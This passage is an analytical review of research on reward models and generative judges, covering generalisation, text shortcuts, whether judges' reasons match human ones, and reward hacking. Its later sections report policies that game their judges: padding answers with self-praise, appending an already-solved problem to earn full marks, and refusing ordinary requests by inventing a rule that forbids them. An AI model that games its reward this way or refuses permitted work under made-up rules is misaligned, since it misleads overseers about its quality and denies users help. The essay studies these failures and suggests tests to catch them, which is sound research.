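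Without the final image stage, the judge still averages 72.6%, 6 points above the generative baseline. Wang and colleagues conclude that it acquires most of its ability in the earlier stages. That is fair, but those stages also draw on multimodal data. The caption stage uses preference labels from multimodal datasets, and distillation trains the model on the images themselves. Measuring direct transfer from text to images would require testing the judge on images right after the text stage, and the ablations don't include that test.

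The larger volume of data could also explain the gain, because the baselines weren't trained on any of the 400,000 text pairs. Text-only pairs also helped the scalar models in *BaseReward*, so written reasoning isn't necessary for this kind of transfer, and a scalar model might have gained as much from the text stage.

The method seems to need few labelled images. Wang and colleagues report substantial gains with only 5,000 pairs in the final stage, and improvements in models from 1B to 14B parameters. This is useful to a developer who can't afford more annotation, whether or not the judge has learned any principles.

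### The same data with different outputs

Wang and colleagues trained scalar and generative baselines on the same multimodal pairs, and they were about equal at spotting hallucinations. The table gives the baselines' overall accuracy. The last column averages results from tests of generated images, answers about videos, and generated videos.

| Baseline | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Generated images and video tasks |
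|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 4B | 61.2% | 71.2% | 72.7% |
| Generative, 4B | 60.5% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| Scalar, 8B | 64.3% | 74.9% | 73.4% |
| Generative, 8B | 66.6% | 76.2% | 74.3% |

The scalar baseline scores higher on every average at 4B parameters, but the generative baseline does at 8B. Larger models may benefit more from the generative format, but two sizes aren't enough to establish that, and most of the gaps are small. On this evidence, whether the model outputs a number or a written verdict has no consistent effect on accuracy.

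In a text-only comparison, *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found a much clearer difference between generative and scalar reward models. Both types were trained on the same preference data, Unified-Feedback, then tested on 1,000 held-out pairs from that source and on two outside benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and HHH-Alignment tests whether the model favours helpful, honest and harmless answers.

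| Judge | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 3B | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Generative, 3B | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| Scalar, 8B | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative, 8B | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |

The scalar models do better than the generative baselines on familiar data but worse on new data, trailing by about 6 points on RewardBench. These baselines output only a label for the better answer, with no principles or reasons. A generative judge can therefore generalise much better than a scalar one without any principles, and some of the lead that Zhou and colleagues found over their scalar model may also come from generative judging rather than from principles.

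The reason for the gap is less clear. Wang and colleagues argue in *GRAM* that the ranking loss is such a strong signal that a scalar model overfits easily. A generative judge has to process both answers and an instruction in one sequence, and they think this harder, more varied task helps it generalise.

Another possibility is that the generative judge forgets less because it keeps its original output layer. One experiment partly supports this. When Wang and colleagues added an ordinary text-generation loss to scalar training, the 8B scalar model rose from 74.1% to 77.4% on RewardBench and from 76.0% to 79.7% on HHH-Alignment, which closed more than half of the gap to the generative judge. But the same change made the 3B scalar model worse on both benchmarks.

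Seeing both answers at once may also help the generative judge, although in *You Only Judge Once* the benefit depended heavily on the base model.

### Training without preference labels

*GRAM* goes beyond the baselines with an extra stage that uses no preference labels. The model first learns to write two different responses to each prompt, from 400,000 response pairs. It then learns to choose between responses, with a technique called label smoothing that discourages overconfidence. If z is the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the other, and ε is the amount of smoothing, the loss is

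−log σ(z) + ε·z

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps pushing z upwards, while the second pushes it back down. The two balance when σ(z) = 1 − ε. *GRAM* uses ε = 0.1, so training moves the judge towards 90% confidence, which is a logit gap of log 9, or about 2.2. A shortcut that works on nearly every training pair can't drive the gap much higher.

The full method raises the 8B judge to 85.1% on RewardBench and 85.4% on HHH-Alignment, about 5 points above the generative baseline on each. Smoothing alone raises the RewardBench score by 0.7 points and lowers the HHH-Alignment score by 0.8. Most of the improvement therefore depends on the stage without labels, which uses no preferences or principles in training.

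That stage also helps with a new task. After training on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, Wang and colleagues got these results:

| Unlabelled data in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with all summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, including some summaries | 71.6% |
| Only summaries | 74.7% |

Even unlabelled text from other tasks adds 11 points, and unlabelled summaries add 18. A judge can therefore seem to generalise to a new task partly because it was already trained on similar unlabelled material. Tests of vision-language judges have the same problem, because a dataset may be new to the preference training even though the base model was trained on many similar images and conversations.

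A weak judge can also fail because selection exposes it to answers unlike its training data. Wang and colleagues used their judges for best-of-N selection and scored the chosen answers with a separate reward model, trained on data closer to the test. For the baseline judges, this score started to fall once the divergence from ordinary sampling passed 3, which corresponds to about 54 answers by their formula, log N − (N − 1)/N. With more answers to choose from, the judges increasingly picked ones they overrated, a problem that *GRAM* reduced.

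### How the score is calculated

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed that models with no written reasons at all can differ sharply in how they generalise. They compared two ways of getting a score from a language model. An explicit reward model is a scalar model with a score head. An implicit one uses the model's own probabilities, as in DPO:

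r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds this way from six text models of 1B to 8B parameters, three times each. The explicit models were usually more accurate when the test answers were paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did about as well or better.

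An explicit reward model scores an answer from its hidden state, so raising the score of "there is no rider" should also raise the score of "nobody is on the motorcycle" if the two have similar hidden states. Training an implicit reward model instead raises the probability of particular words, so the paraphrase's score may stay the same or even fall.

A claim that a model "generalises better" needs to state how the new data differ from the training data. The explicit models did better on new wording but not on new subjects. A vision-language judge could likewise do well on new photographs and badly on answers from a policy with a different writing style. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their scalar model learned from the polished answers of instruction-tuned models and so became poor at scoring the rougher answers of policies without such tuning.

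In a supplementary analysis, Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about explicit models also held for generative judges that use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score, so their finding about implicit models isn't a criticism of generative judges. Neither the explicit models nor these judges write criteria, so the study doesn't show whether writing them would help.

The study also found that an implicit model, which can generate answers as well as score them, can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them. This rules out the explanation that implicit models have a harder job because they must learn to do both. Razin and colleagues used graphs and asked for a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly ahead of the explicit model's 98.0%, but never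 produced a correct route itself. This is also a counterexample to the earlier objection that a model can't reliably grade a question it can't answer, though it may be an unusual case, because such routes are far easier to check than to find.

### Does preference training damage vision?

A judge that relies less on the image after training will fail on new images, even if its criteria are sensible. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in scalar models that judge generated images. Its visual tests reverse the usual comparison by keeping the image fixed and requiring the model to score the correct caption above an incorrect one. The captions test counting, spatial relations and which attribute belongs to which object.

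The first test compared HPSv3, a scalar model trained on more than a million preference pairs, with its base model. A second, controlled experiment used a 2B Qwen3 vision-language model. The table compares accuracy on these visual tests with accuracy at predicting human choices between images.

| Model | Human choices | Visual tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, base model | 56.6% | 89.4% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% |
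| Qwen3 2B, base model | 55.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 2B, trained on preferences | 66.3% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3 2B, preferences and CrossPairs | 66.3% | 85.3% |

Preference training raised HPSv3's agreement with people by about 10 points but lowered its visual accuracy by 13. In the 2B model, agreement rose by about 11 points and accuracy fell by 7. Su and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to aesthetic shortcuts. The two images in an ordinary preference pair differ in style and polish as well as in accuracy, so a model can often predict the choice from style and polish alone.

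The proposed remedy, CrossPairs, trains the model on the reversed comparison, in which each pair has one image and two captions, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". Because there is only one image, the model can't use image style to choose between the captions. Adding about 37,000 of these pairs to 120,000 ordinary ones restored average visual accuracy to the base model's level without reducing agreement with people.

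The tests may overstate how much visual ability the reward models lost. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves an arbitrary constant in all scores for the same prompt, and here the prompt is the caption. The visual tests compare scores for two different captions, so these constants affect the result. The base models don't have this problem, because Su and colleagues tested them by asking whether the image matched the caption and using the probability of "Yes" as the score.

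Two of their results support this explanation. Accuracy on the visual tests was lower early in preference training than later, which is odd if training gradually erodes vision but makes sense if a new score head starts with arbitrary offsets. When they averaged the trained model's weights with the base model's, the visual results were especially poor for mixtures close to the base model. The base model's vision was presumably intact, so the trained score head probably couldn't score the mixture's hidden states properly.

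A test with two images and two captions would avoid the problem. If caption c₁ matches image x₁ and caption c₂ matches image x₂, the quantity

[r(x₁, c₁) − r(x₁, c₂)] − [r(x₂, c₁) − r(x₂, c₂)]

should be positive. A constant for either caption appears once in each bracket and cancels, and a constant for either image cancels within its own bracket. Winoground, one of the benchmarks Su and colleagues used, already has sets of this form.

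Some of the benefit of CrossPairs remains when the constants can't affect the result. This is the case when a reward model picks the best of 50 images for a single caption, because every score contains the same constant. The CrossPairs model's choices from the image generator SD-Turbo matched the requested content 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the next-best reward model. With the stronger generator FLUX.1-Schnell, the figures were 78.1% and 75.7%. The gains are modest, and the other reward models had different training data.

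The recovery is also uneven across visual skills. On one test of spatial relations, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 73.2% with preference training and returned to 92.2% with CrossPairs. On another, it fell from 87.3% to 78.9% with preference training and fell further to 74.5% with CrossPairs. Training pairs in the same format as the test may teach the model to recognise particular kinds of caption error more than they improve its general vision.

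The most relevant result for generative judges comes from Su and colleagues, who trained the probability of "Yes" directly, without a score head. Visual accuracy stayed near the base model's level, although agreement with people was about 2 points lower. A judge that keeps its original output layer may do well on unfamiliar images because it retains more of the base model's abilities. An accuracy test would not distinguish those retained abilities from a learned principle.

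UnifiedReward-Think learned to compare two images and write its reasons. When Su and colleagues used it to rate single images instead, its ratings predicted human choices only 53.6% of the time, below the 57.1% for CLIP, which has no preference training. A person who understood why one image was better could presumably rate each image alone, so the model's skill seems to depend on the format it learned in.

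### Shortcuts in the text

A reward model that judges answers about images can also ignore the image. If annotators mostly preferred cautious wording, the model can match their preferences by favouring words such as "likely" and "appears". It will then fail on new data in which the confident answer is right. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), a study of multimodal reward models, identifies such text-only shortcuts as a major cause of poor generalisation. It proposes giving more weight during training to the pairs on which these shortcuts fail.

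Much of MSRL's training is on text, so it is an obvious place to check whether learned principles generalise. Wang and colleagues replaced the images in VL-RewardBench with GPT-5 descriptions and tested caption-trained judges on them. Accuracy ranged from 73.8% to 75.5%, depending on how much text-only data was in the mix. The finished 8B judge averages 75.9% with the real images. If the figures are comparable, seeing the image adds almost no accuracy over reading a good description of it.

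One explanation is that GPT-5's descriptions contain nearly everything the judge needs. Another is that the wording of the answers often reveals the correct verdict, so neither the image nor the description matters much. A control run with no image and no description is missing. Textual shortcuts would account for most of the score if accuracy stayed near 70% in that run, and for almost none of it if accuracy fell to around 50%.

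The same experiment offers little evidence that mixing in text-only data helps. Wang and colleagues say accuracy clearly drops when the caption stage has no text-only data, but that version scored 74.6%, higher than two of the four mixtures. With 1,250 pairs, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the differences may all be noise.

Swapping the image is a stricter test than removing it. In the question about the motorcycle's rider, replacing the photograph with one in which a man is riding makes "A man" the better answer without changing the text of either answer. A judge that relies on the text will give the same verdict for both photographs. Zhou and colleagues report neither kind of test for their judge, so some of its accuracy on unseen datasets could come from preferences about wording that those datasets share.

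### How to test the principles themselves

All of these comparisons change the whole judge at once. Reinforcement learning may improve the criteria that a judge writes, its ability to read images, or its skill at turning an analysis into scores, and any of the three could raise accuracy on new data. To isolate the criteria, one could have one judge write them and another apply them:

| | Untrained judge scores the answers | Trained judge scores the answers |
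|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge's criteria | Starting accuracy | Effect of better reading and scoring |
| Trained judge's criteria | Effect of better criteria | Both effects together |

If the trained judge's criteria make the untrained judge more accurate on datasets new to both, training has improved the criteria in a way that transfers. If accuracy rises only when the trained judge does the scoring, training has mostly improved something other than the criteria.

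Criteria passed from one judge to another must not reveal the first judge's verdict. In Generative RLHF-V, the judge sees both answers before it writes the criteria, so a second judge would know which answer to pick from a criterion such as "mentions several possible flavours". The safest design is to have the first judge write the criteria from the image and question alone. This would probably require retraining it, because it learned to write criteria after seeing the answers.

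Another control would replace the trained judge's criteria for each question with those it generated for a different question in the same dataset. If the swapped criteria worked equally well, the judge would have learned a useful general checklist rather than how to choose criteria for each case. The test data should also include pairs where the preferred answer depends on the stated standard, like those in *Omni-Reward*, because almost any sensible criteria favour the better answer on an easy pair.

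The experiment would need only about 1,500 pairs per condition to detect a 3-point difference (two standard errors) at around 78% accuracy, and fewer if every condition used the same pairs. Zhou and colleagues came closest to running it when they supplied the annotators' principles at test time. However, they tested whether a judge can use principles that people wrote, while the claim about learned principles concerns those the judge writes itself.

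## Whether the written reasons determine the score, and how rewards are gamed

Good criteria help only if the judge applies them. A judge could write "accuracy about the image" as its first criterion and then choose the longer answer because of its length. That rationale wouldn't help a developer find the cause of a bad verdict, because the stated criterion didn't affect the verdict.

A rationale is sound if it identifies the differences that matter, such as the empty seat on the motorcycle. A sound rationale doesn't necessarily determine the verdict; it does so only if a different rationale would have led to a different verdict. Researchers have mostly measured soundness. Earlier results on the role of the reasons are mixed. UnifiedReward-Think lost only one point of accuracy when it skipped its reasons, while SPCT lost 2.4 points without its principles.

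### How a guess earns the full reward

A reward based only on the label treats a sound judgement and a lucky guess alike. Suppose a judge finds the real difference on some pairs and guesses on the rest. If its accuracy is a, the share of its correct verdicts that are lucky guesses is

(1 − a) / a

At 80% accuracy, that is a quarter of them. On a mathematics problem with an open answer, however, a guess is almost never right, so a correct answer is good evidence of sound reasoning.

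Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often judges gave flawed critiques when their verdicts were correct. They used HelpSteer3, a text-only dataset whose annotators explained their choices. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human one, and treated a critique as flawed if the two had too little in common. For correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a 7B judge.

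Gemini and Claude choose the right answer on 82% and 80% of HelpSteer3 pairs. If all their errors came from random guessing, lucky guesses would make up 22% and 24% of their correct choices. The measured shares of correct choices whose reasons don't match the annotator's are higher, perhaps because shortcuts pick the right answer more often than guesses do. The measure may also be too strict, since a judge can notice a real flaw that the annotator didn't mention.

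Lucky guesses also distort training. Suppose four of eight sampled judgements are based on the real flaw and the other four are guesses, two of them correct. GRPO reinforces all six correct judgements equally, even though two have no sound basis.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* introduces rationale consistency, which is roughly the share of people's reasons that a judge also gives. Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University built the test from HelpSteer3. GPT-5 split each annotator's explanation into separate, specific reasons, and the researchers kept comparisons with three to seven of them. The judge has to list five reasons before its verdict, and another language model scores how well they match the human ones, from 0 to 1. For each comparison, the result is

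total score of the matches / number of human reasons

Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single vague remark can't count several times.

In one example, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Response A leaves out the product's name and exceeds the limit, and the experts preferred response B. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the four human reasons, for a score of 75%. None of o3-mini's reasons matched. It credited B for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", but the label doesn't show that they meet the limit.

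Among 19 language models, even the best scored only around 40% on rationale consistency. Although o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Using Qwen-Plus or DeepSeek-R1 as the matching model gave nearly identical scores.

The researchers describe right verdicts with wrong reasons as "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its aims during training. Their measurements don't show that a judge is hiding its aims, or that a judge whose reasons match the human ones used them to reach its verdict. The score also counts only which human reasons appear, so adding a false reason doesn't directly lower it.

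### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The Qwen researchers then used the human reasons in training. Their reward is

R = rationale reward × outcome reward

The outcome reward is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The rationale reward is average precision, a search-engine measure that is higher when the best items come first. Each reason in the judge's list that matches a human one contributes the share of reasons, up to and including that one, that match. The reward is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons.

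If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match human ones, the rationale reward is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the judge's fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. A right verdict with no matching reasons gets no reward, unlike in R1-Reward's formula. Adding more reasons at the end can't lower this reward, and training doesn't limit the list's length, so a judge has an incentive to keep adding them.

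The controlled comparison used the same training pipeline with and without the rationale reward. Both benchmarks are text-only.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

During training, the versions with the verdict-only and combined rewards earned almost the same outcome reward, but their reasons diverged. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 was 25.1% before training. It fell to 21.1% with the verdict-only reward and rose to 37.2% with the combined one. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with the verdict-only reward and fell to almost zero with the combined one.

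This is strong evidence that rewarding only the label can make reasons worse while verdicts improve. The accuracy gain is harder to interpret because the combined reward also gives the judge more human information. A fairer baseline would be a judge that learned to imitate the human reasons before verdict-only training. The improvement in reasons was mostly limited to familiar data. On creative writing, with different annotators, rationale consistency rose by only 1.4 points over the starting model.

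When the researchers dropped the outcome reward and kept the rationale reward, the judge started giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. They report no figures for this version, but it shows that good reasons do not automatically lead to the matching verdict.

### Supervising critiques with human feedback

Wang and colleagues also reward critiques that agree with human ones, but they keep a full point for any right verdict:

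- −1 for an output in the wrong format
- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 for a right verdict
- up to 1 more if the critique also agrees with the human one

A language model extracts the main arguments from both critiques and measures their overlap with the F1 score, which penalizes missing and extra arguments. Wang and colleagues chose F1 because a reward based only on recall, the share of human arguments covered, tended to cause reward hacking.

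Even a strong model judges critiques more accurately when it can compare them with a human critique. On 49 hand-checked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was right 73% of the time without a human critique and 92% of the time with one. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, but it suggests that a language model alone is a poor check on another model's reasons.

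Few preference datasets include written explanations, so Wang and colleagues tried rewarding critiques on the examples with explanations and only verdicts on the rest. The judge did worse than one trained with verdict rewards alone, which they attribute to conflicting reward signals. They then added MetaRM, a scalar model that learns from the human-annotated examples to predict how much reward a critique deserves. They keep retraining it as the judge changes, because a fixed version became less accurate during training.

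Removing the critique reward lowered the 7B judge's average over seven text benchmarks to 61.6%. The full method's seven scores average 63.4%, not the 64.8% printed in the paper, so the gain from the critique reward is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with a different base and different training data, averages 68.7%. At this size, better critiques don't make the generative judge more accurate than a good scalar model.

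The critiques did help on HumanEval+, a set of coding problems where a program checks the solutions. A 7B policy solved 77.1% of the problems. When a judge chose the best of eight solutions, the score fell to 75.0% with the verdict-only judge and rose to 86.0% with the judge trained on critiques. When Gemini revised solutions using only the judges' critiques, the scores were 82.3% and 87.2%, respectively. These tests don't depend on how closely a critique resembles a human one, so they are better evidence that the critiques are useful than a higher overlap score would be.

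### Whether a stated criterion changes the verdict

Both of those studies use text-only data. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests whether multimodal judges can follow one stated criterion at a time. One answer about a photograph may be more expressive while another contains fewer invented details, so which answer is better depends on the criterion. The benchmark has 425 image questions and 1,425 human judgements, with five possible criteria for open-ended answers and five for reasoning. Three annotators judged each pair of answers.

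The strictest measure, pluralistic accuracy, is the share of pairs on which a judge gets every criterion right. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 32.8% on open-ended answers and 53.2% on reasoning. The open-ended pairs have about 3.3 criteria each, and o4-mini's average accuracy per criterion is 69.7%. If its errors were independent, it would get every criterion right on about 30% of these pairs. Errors on individual criteria would therefore produce about the result observed, which Xiong and colleagues interpret as a failure to follow criteria consistently. The pairs are also unusually hard, because Xiong and colleagues discarded those on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality.

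Trade-off sensitivity is a more relevant measure of whether the criterion affects the verdict. It uses only the pairs on which people preferred different answers under different criteria. A judge passes if its verdict also changes between at least two of the conflicting criteria, even if it gets both wrong. A judge that chose at random for each criterion would pass at least half the time.

| Judge | Open-ended answers | Reasoning |
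|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, no judge training | 36.1% | 66.1% |
| UnifiedReward | 16.5% | 22.0% |
| R1-Reward | 45.6% | 62.4% |
| o4-mini | 64.6% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 84.4% |

UnifiedReward usually chose the same answer regardless of the criterion, and did so much more often than the untrained model. This would be expected if the judge formed one overall preference and applied it to every criterion. Position bias could also produce this pattern, because a judge that always chooses the first answer will choose the same one for every criterion. Running each comparison with the answers in both orders would distinguish the two explanations.

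Specialised judges improved on visual grounding, meaning whether an answer refers to what is visible in the image. R1-Reward's accuracy on this criterion was 60.7% for open-ended answers, up from 51.7% for its base model. But it scored 49.7% on avoiding hallucination and 46.6% on reasoning, about the same as guessing, so a judge can write about accuracy and still be unable to tell which answer is more accurate.

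### The policy that praised itself

A policy can exploit a judge that treats claims in an answer as evidence. In Generative RLHF-V, Zhou and colleagues normally train the judge and the policy for two epochs each, but they trained both for five to test over-training.

The resulting policy added self-praise to its answers. When asked to name a famous sight in a photograph, it correctly identified Diamond Head in Hawaii, then described its answer as comprehensive and meeting the highest standards of accuracy. When asked how the crater formed, it gave a vague list of causes, including volcanic activity, erosion and human influence, then spent a paragraph praising the answer's originality and critical thinking. The normally trained policy explained that rising magma had met groundwater and caused a steam explosion.

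The scores below are for Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Benchmark | Before training | Two epochs | Five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | 81.30 | 103.55 | 113.34 |
| LLaVA-Bench-Wilder | 61.80 | 71.98 | 73.68 |
| MIA-Bench | 52.58 | 62.31 | 58.72 |
| MM-Vet | 60.32 | 63.92 | 58.52 |
| MM-Vet-v2 | 52.98 | 59.11 | 50.87 |
| Average | 61.80 | 72.17 | 71.03 |

The over-trained policy did worse than the original model on both versions of MM-Vet. But its average over all five benchmarks was only 1.1 points below the normal policy's, because the LLaVA-Bench scores hid most of the loss.

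Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which compares the LLaVA-Bench answers with reference answers, tended to repeat the policy's praise in its own assessment. This praise was responsible for the over-trained policy's apparent lead. When they removed the praise and rescored the answers, the over-trained policy fell below the normal one.

They hypothesize that over-training damaged the judge's optical character recognition, the ability to read text in images, so the judge relied on the text of the answer and stopped checking it against the picture. They don't report testing the judge's vision before and after the extra training. The photograph of Diamond Head also isn't a natural test of reading text, so the hypothesis makes more sense as a claim about vision in general.

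The praise also raised GPT-4o's scores, which suggests that damaged vision isn't the full explanation, because GPT-4o had no extra training in this experiment. A judge with intact vision can evidently have the same weakness, and a policy may only need enough training to find it. Zhou and colleagues over-trained the judge and the policy together, so their result doesn't show which matters more. To separate the two effects, they could train a new policy for five epochs with the two-epoch judge, and another for two epochs with the five-epoch judge.

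A benchmark is unreliable when its judge has the same weakness as the training judge. If both give credit for praise, the policy's reward and benchmark score rise together, so training seems to have worked. Using a language model as the scorer doesn't always hide the fault, since MM-Vet also uses one and its scores fell. Praise may help less on a benchmark that scores answers against specific criteria than on one that compares their overall quality.

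Zhou and colleagues deny that self-praise explains their main results, and the evidence mostly supports them, because the normal policy improved on all five benchmarks. But its largest gain, 22 points, was on LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild, where self-praise works best. Their claim that this policy doesn't praise itself is based on selected cases. Counting self-assessments across all its answers would settle the question.

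### Over-optimisation of scalar and generative rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, traces reward hacking to the gap between the estimated reward and true quality. Suppose the reward r is the true quality u of an answer plus an independent error e, both normally distributed around zero. The average true quality of answers with reward r is then

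r × Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(e))

If the two variances are equal, only half of any gain in reward reflects better quality. In this simple case, quality still rises with the reward. Quality can fall when the policy learns a behavior that raises the score but makes the answer worse. Self-praise does this because answers have a length limit, so praise leaves less room for content.

Scalar models have the same problem. In the best-known study, summarised in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimised against an imperfect reward model and measured the results with a stronger one. The stronger model's scores for the outputs eventually fell, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N selection. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline in DPO as the policy moves further from its starting point, even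 though DPO has no separate reward model.

Policies can exploit reward models in crude ways. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, which the policy then produced until training collapsed. In *ScalePRM* (2025), where a generative judge scored solutions to math problems, the policy learned to add an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the judge gave full marks for that problem. Rewards were at their maximum while test accuracy was near zero.

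A policy can also learn new faults. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a separate, more reliable check on answers to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Answers that gained reward during training failed this check more often than answers overall.

None of these studies directly compares a score head with a visual judge that writes reasons under the same amount of training, so they don't show that generative judges are especially vulnerable to self-praise. A score head could also learn that words such as "comprehensive" go with preferred answers. Written judgements do make the problem easier to detect, because anyone reading GPT-4o's assessments could see that it repeated the praise, whereas a scalar model would have returned only a high number.

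### Policies trained against reasoning judges

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites a study in which generative judges that reason before answering did better on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when they were used to train a policy. Reasoning at length may therefore not make a judge harder to exploit.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this in more detail with text-only models. Their standard of quality was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model that scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce its scores, and some also learned its reasoning, while others gave only a score. Liu and colleagues then trained policies against the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. The judges without reasoning still produced their scores as text,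 so the study doesn't test score heads.

Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually hacked the reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed the hacking. Policies trained against the reasoning judges kept improving by both measures, but Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that these scores were misleading.

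One of these policies had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that prohibited them, and add an assessment approving the refusal. All 100 of the answers inspected did this. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, this 8B policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policy scored this high even though GPT-4.1 had no part in its training, so using a different judge for evaluation isn't necessarily an independent check.

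The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, and may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards. Judges that learned to reason only by reinforcement learning, like the one in Generative RLHF-V, lacked the advantage of learning from that reasoning. With the 4B base model, such a judge still agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as the other reasoning judge did, scoring 85.1 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. This agreement, measured on a fixed set of answers, poorly predicted what happened in training, where policies trained with the judge hacked the reward in the same way as policies trained with judges that did not reason.

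These results also affect how to read the policy tests in the earlier studies. The Qwen researchers raised a policy's creative writing score on Arena Hard v2 to 69.1% using the judge trained on verdicts and reasons, compared with 62.0% using the verdict-only judge. Wang and colleagues report that their method leads by an average of 12.9 points on Arena Hard v2, but the lead ranges from 5.5 to 23.3 points depending on which of four models is the judge. Better critiques may well explain these gains, but without human readers it isn't possible to rule out that the policies learned something that appeals to language-model judges.

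### Remedies

Several common remedies did little in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. A KL penalty didn't stop the hacking. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised a 14B judge's agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, but policies trained with that judge still exploited it. Several attempts to warn gpt-oss-120b about the trick in its instructions also failed. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning produced policies that scored higher, by the study's own standard, than judges that wrote about 40. But the policy with the false refusals came from one of the judges that reasoned at greater length.

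Yu and colleagues' image checklists may be more robust because they include reference facts. A policy can't satisfy the item "states that nobody is on the motorcycle" by claiming to be accurate. Their method also builds a fixed set of DPO pairs and discards preferred answers with repetitive loops, so the policy has less opportunity to find weaknesses. They haven't tested the checklists in long reinforcement learning runs, and a checklist with a wrong fact would reward the wrong answer.

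Rules that a program can enforce are useful against known tricks. *ScalePRM* says the added-problem exploit happens when there are no format constraints, such as requiring a single answer section with nothing after it. A filter could also remove self-assessments before the judge reads an answer. But the policy may then find praise that the filter misses, and a strict filter could remove legitimate statements of confidence.

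Retraining the judge on new human feedback addresses the cause more directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that this slows over-optimisation, though each round of retraining helps less than the last. For a vision-language policy, the people giving feedback should see the image and compare the policy's current answers.

Developers can also test for this weakness before training. They can score an answer with and without a sentence of praise to check that the score stays the same, and run the image-swapping test from the previous section. During training, they can have people rate a small sample of answers from each checkpoint, and stop when these ratings fall while the reward keeps rising. Rating these samples costs much less than labelling a full preference dataset, and would probably have caught both the self-praise and the false refusals.
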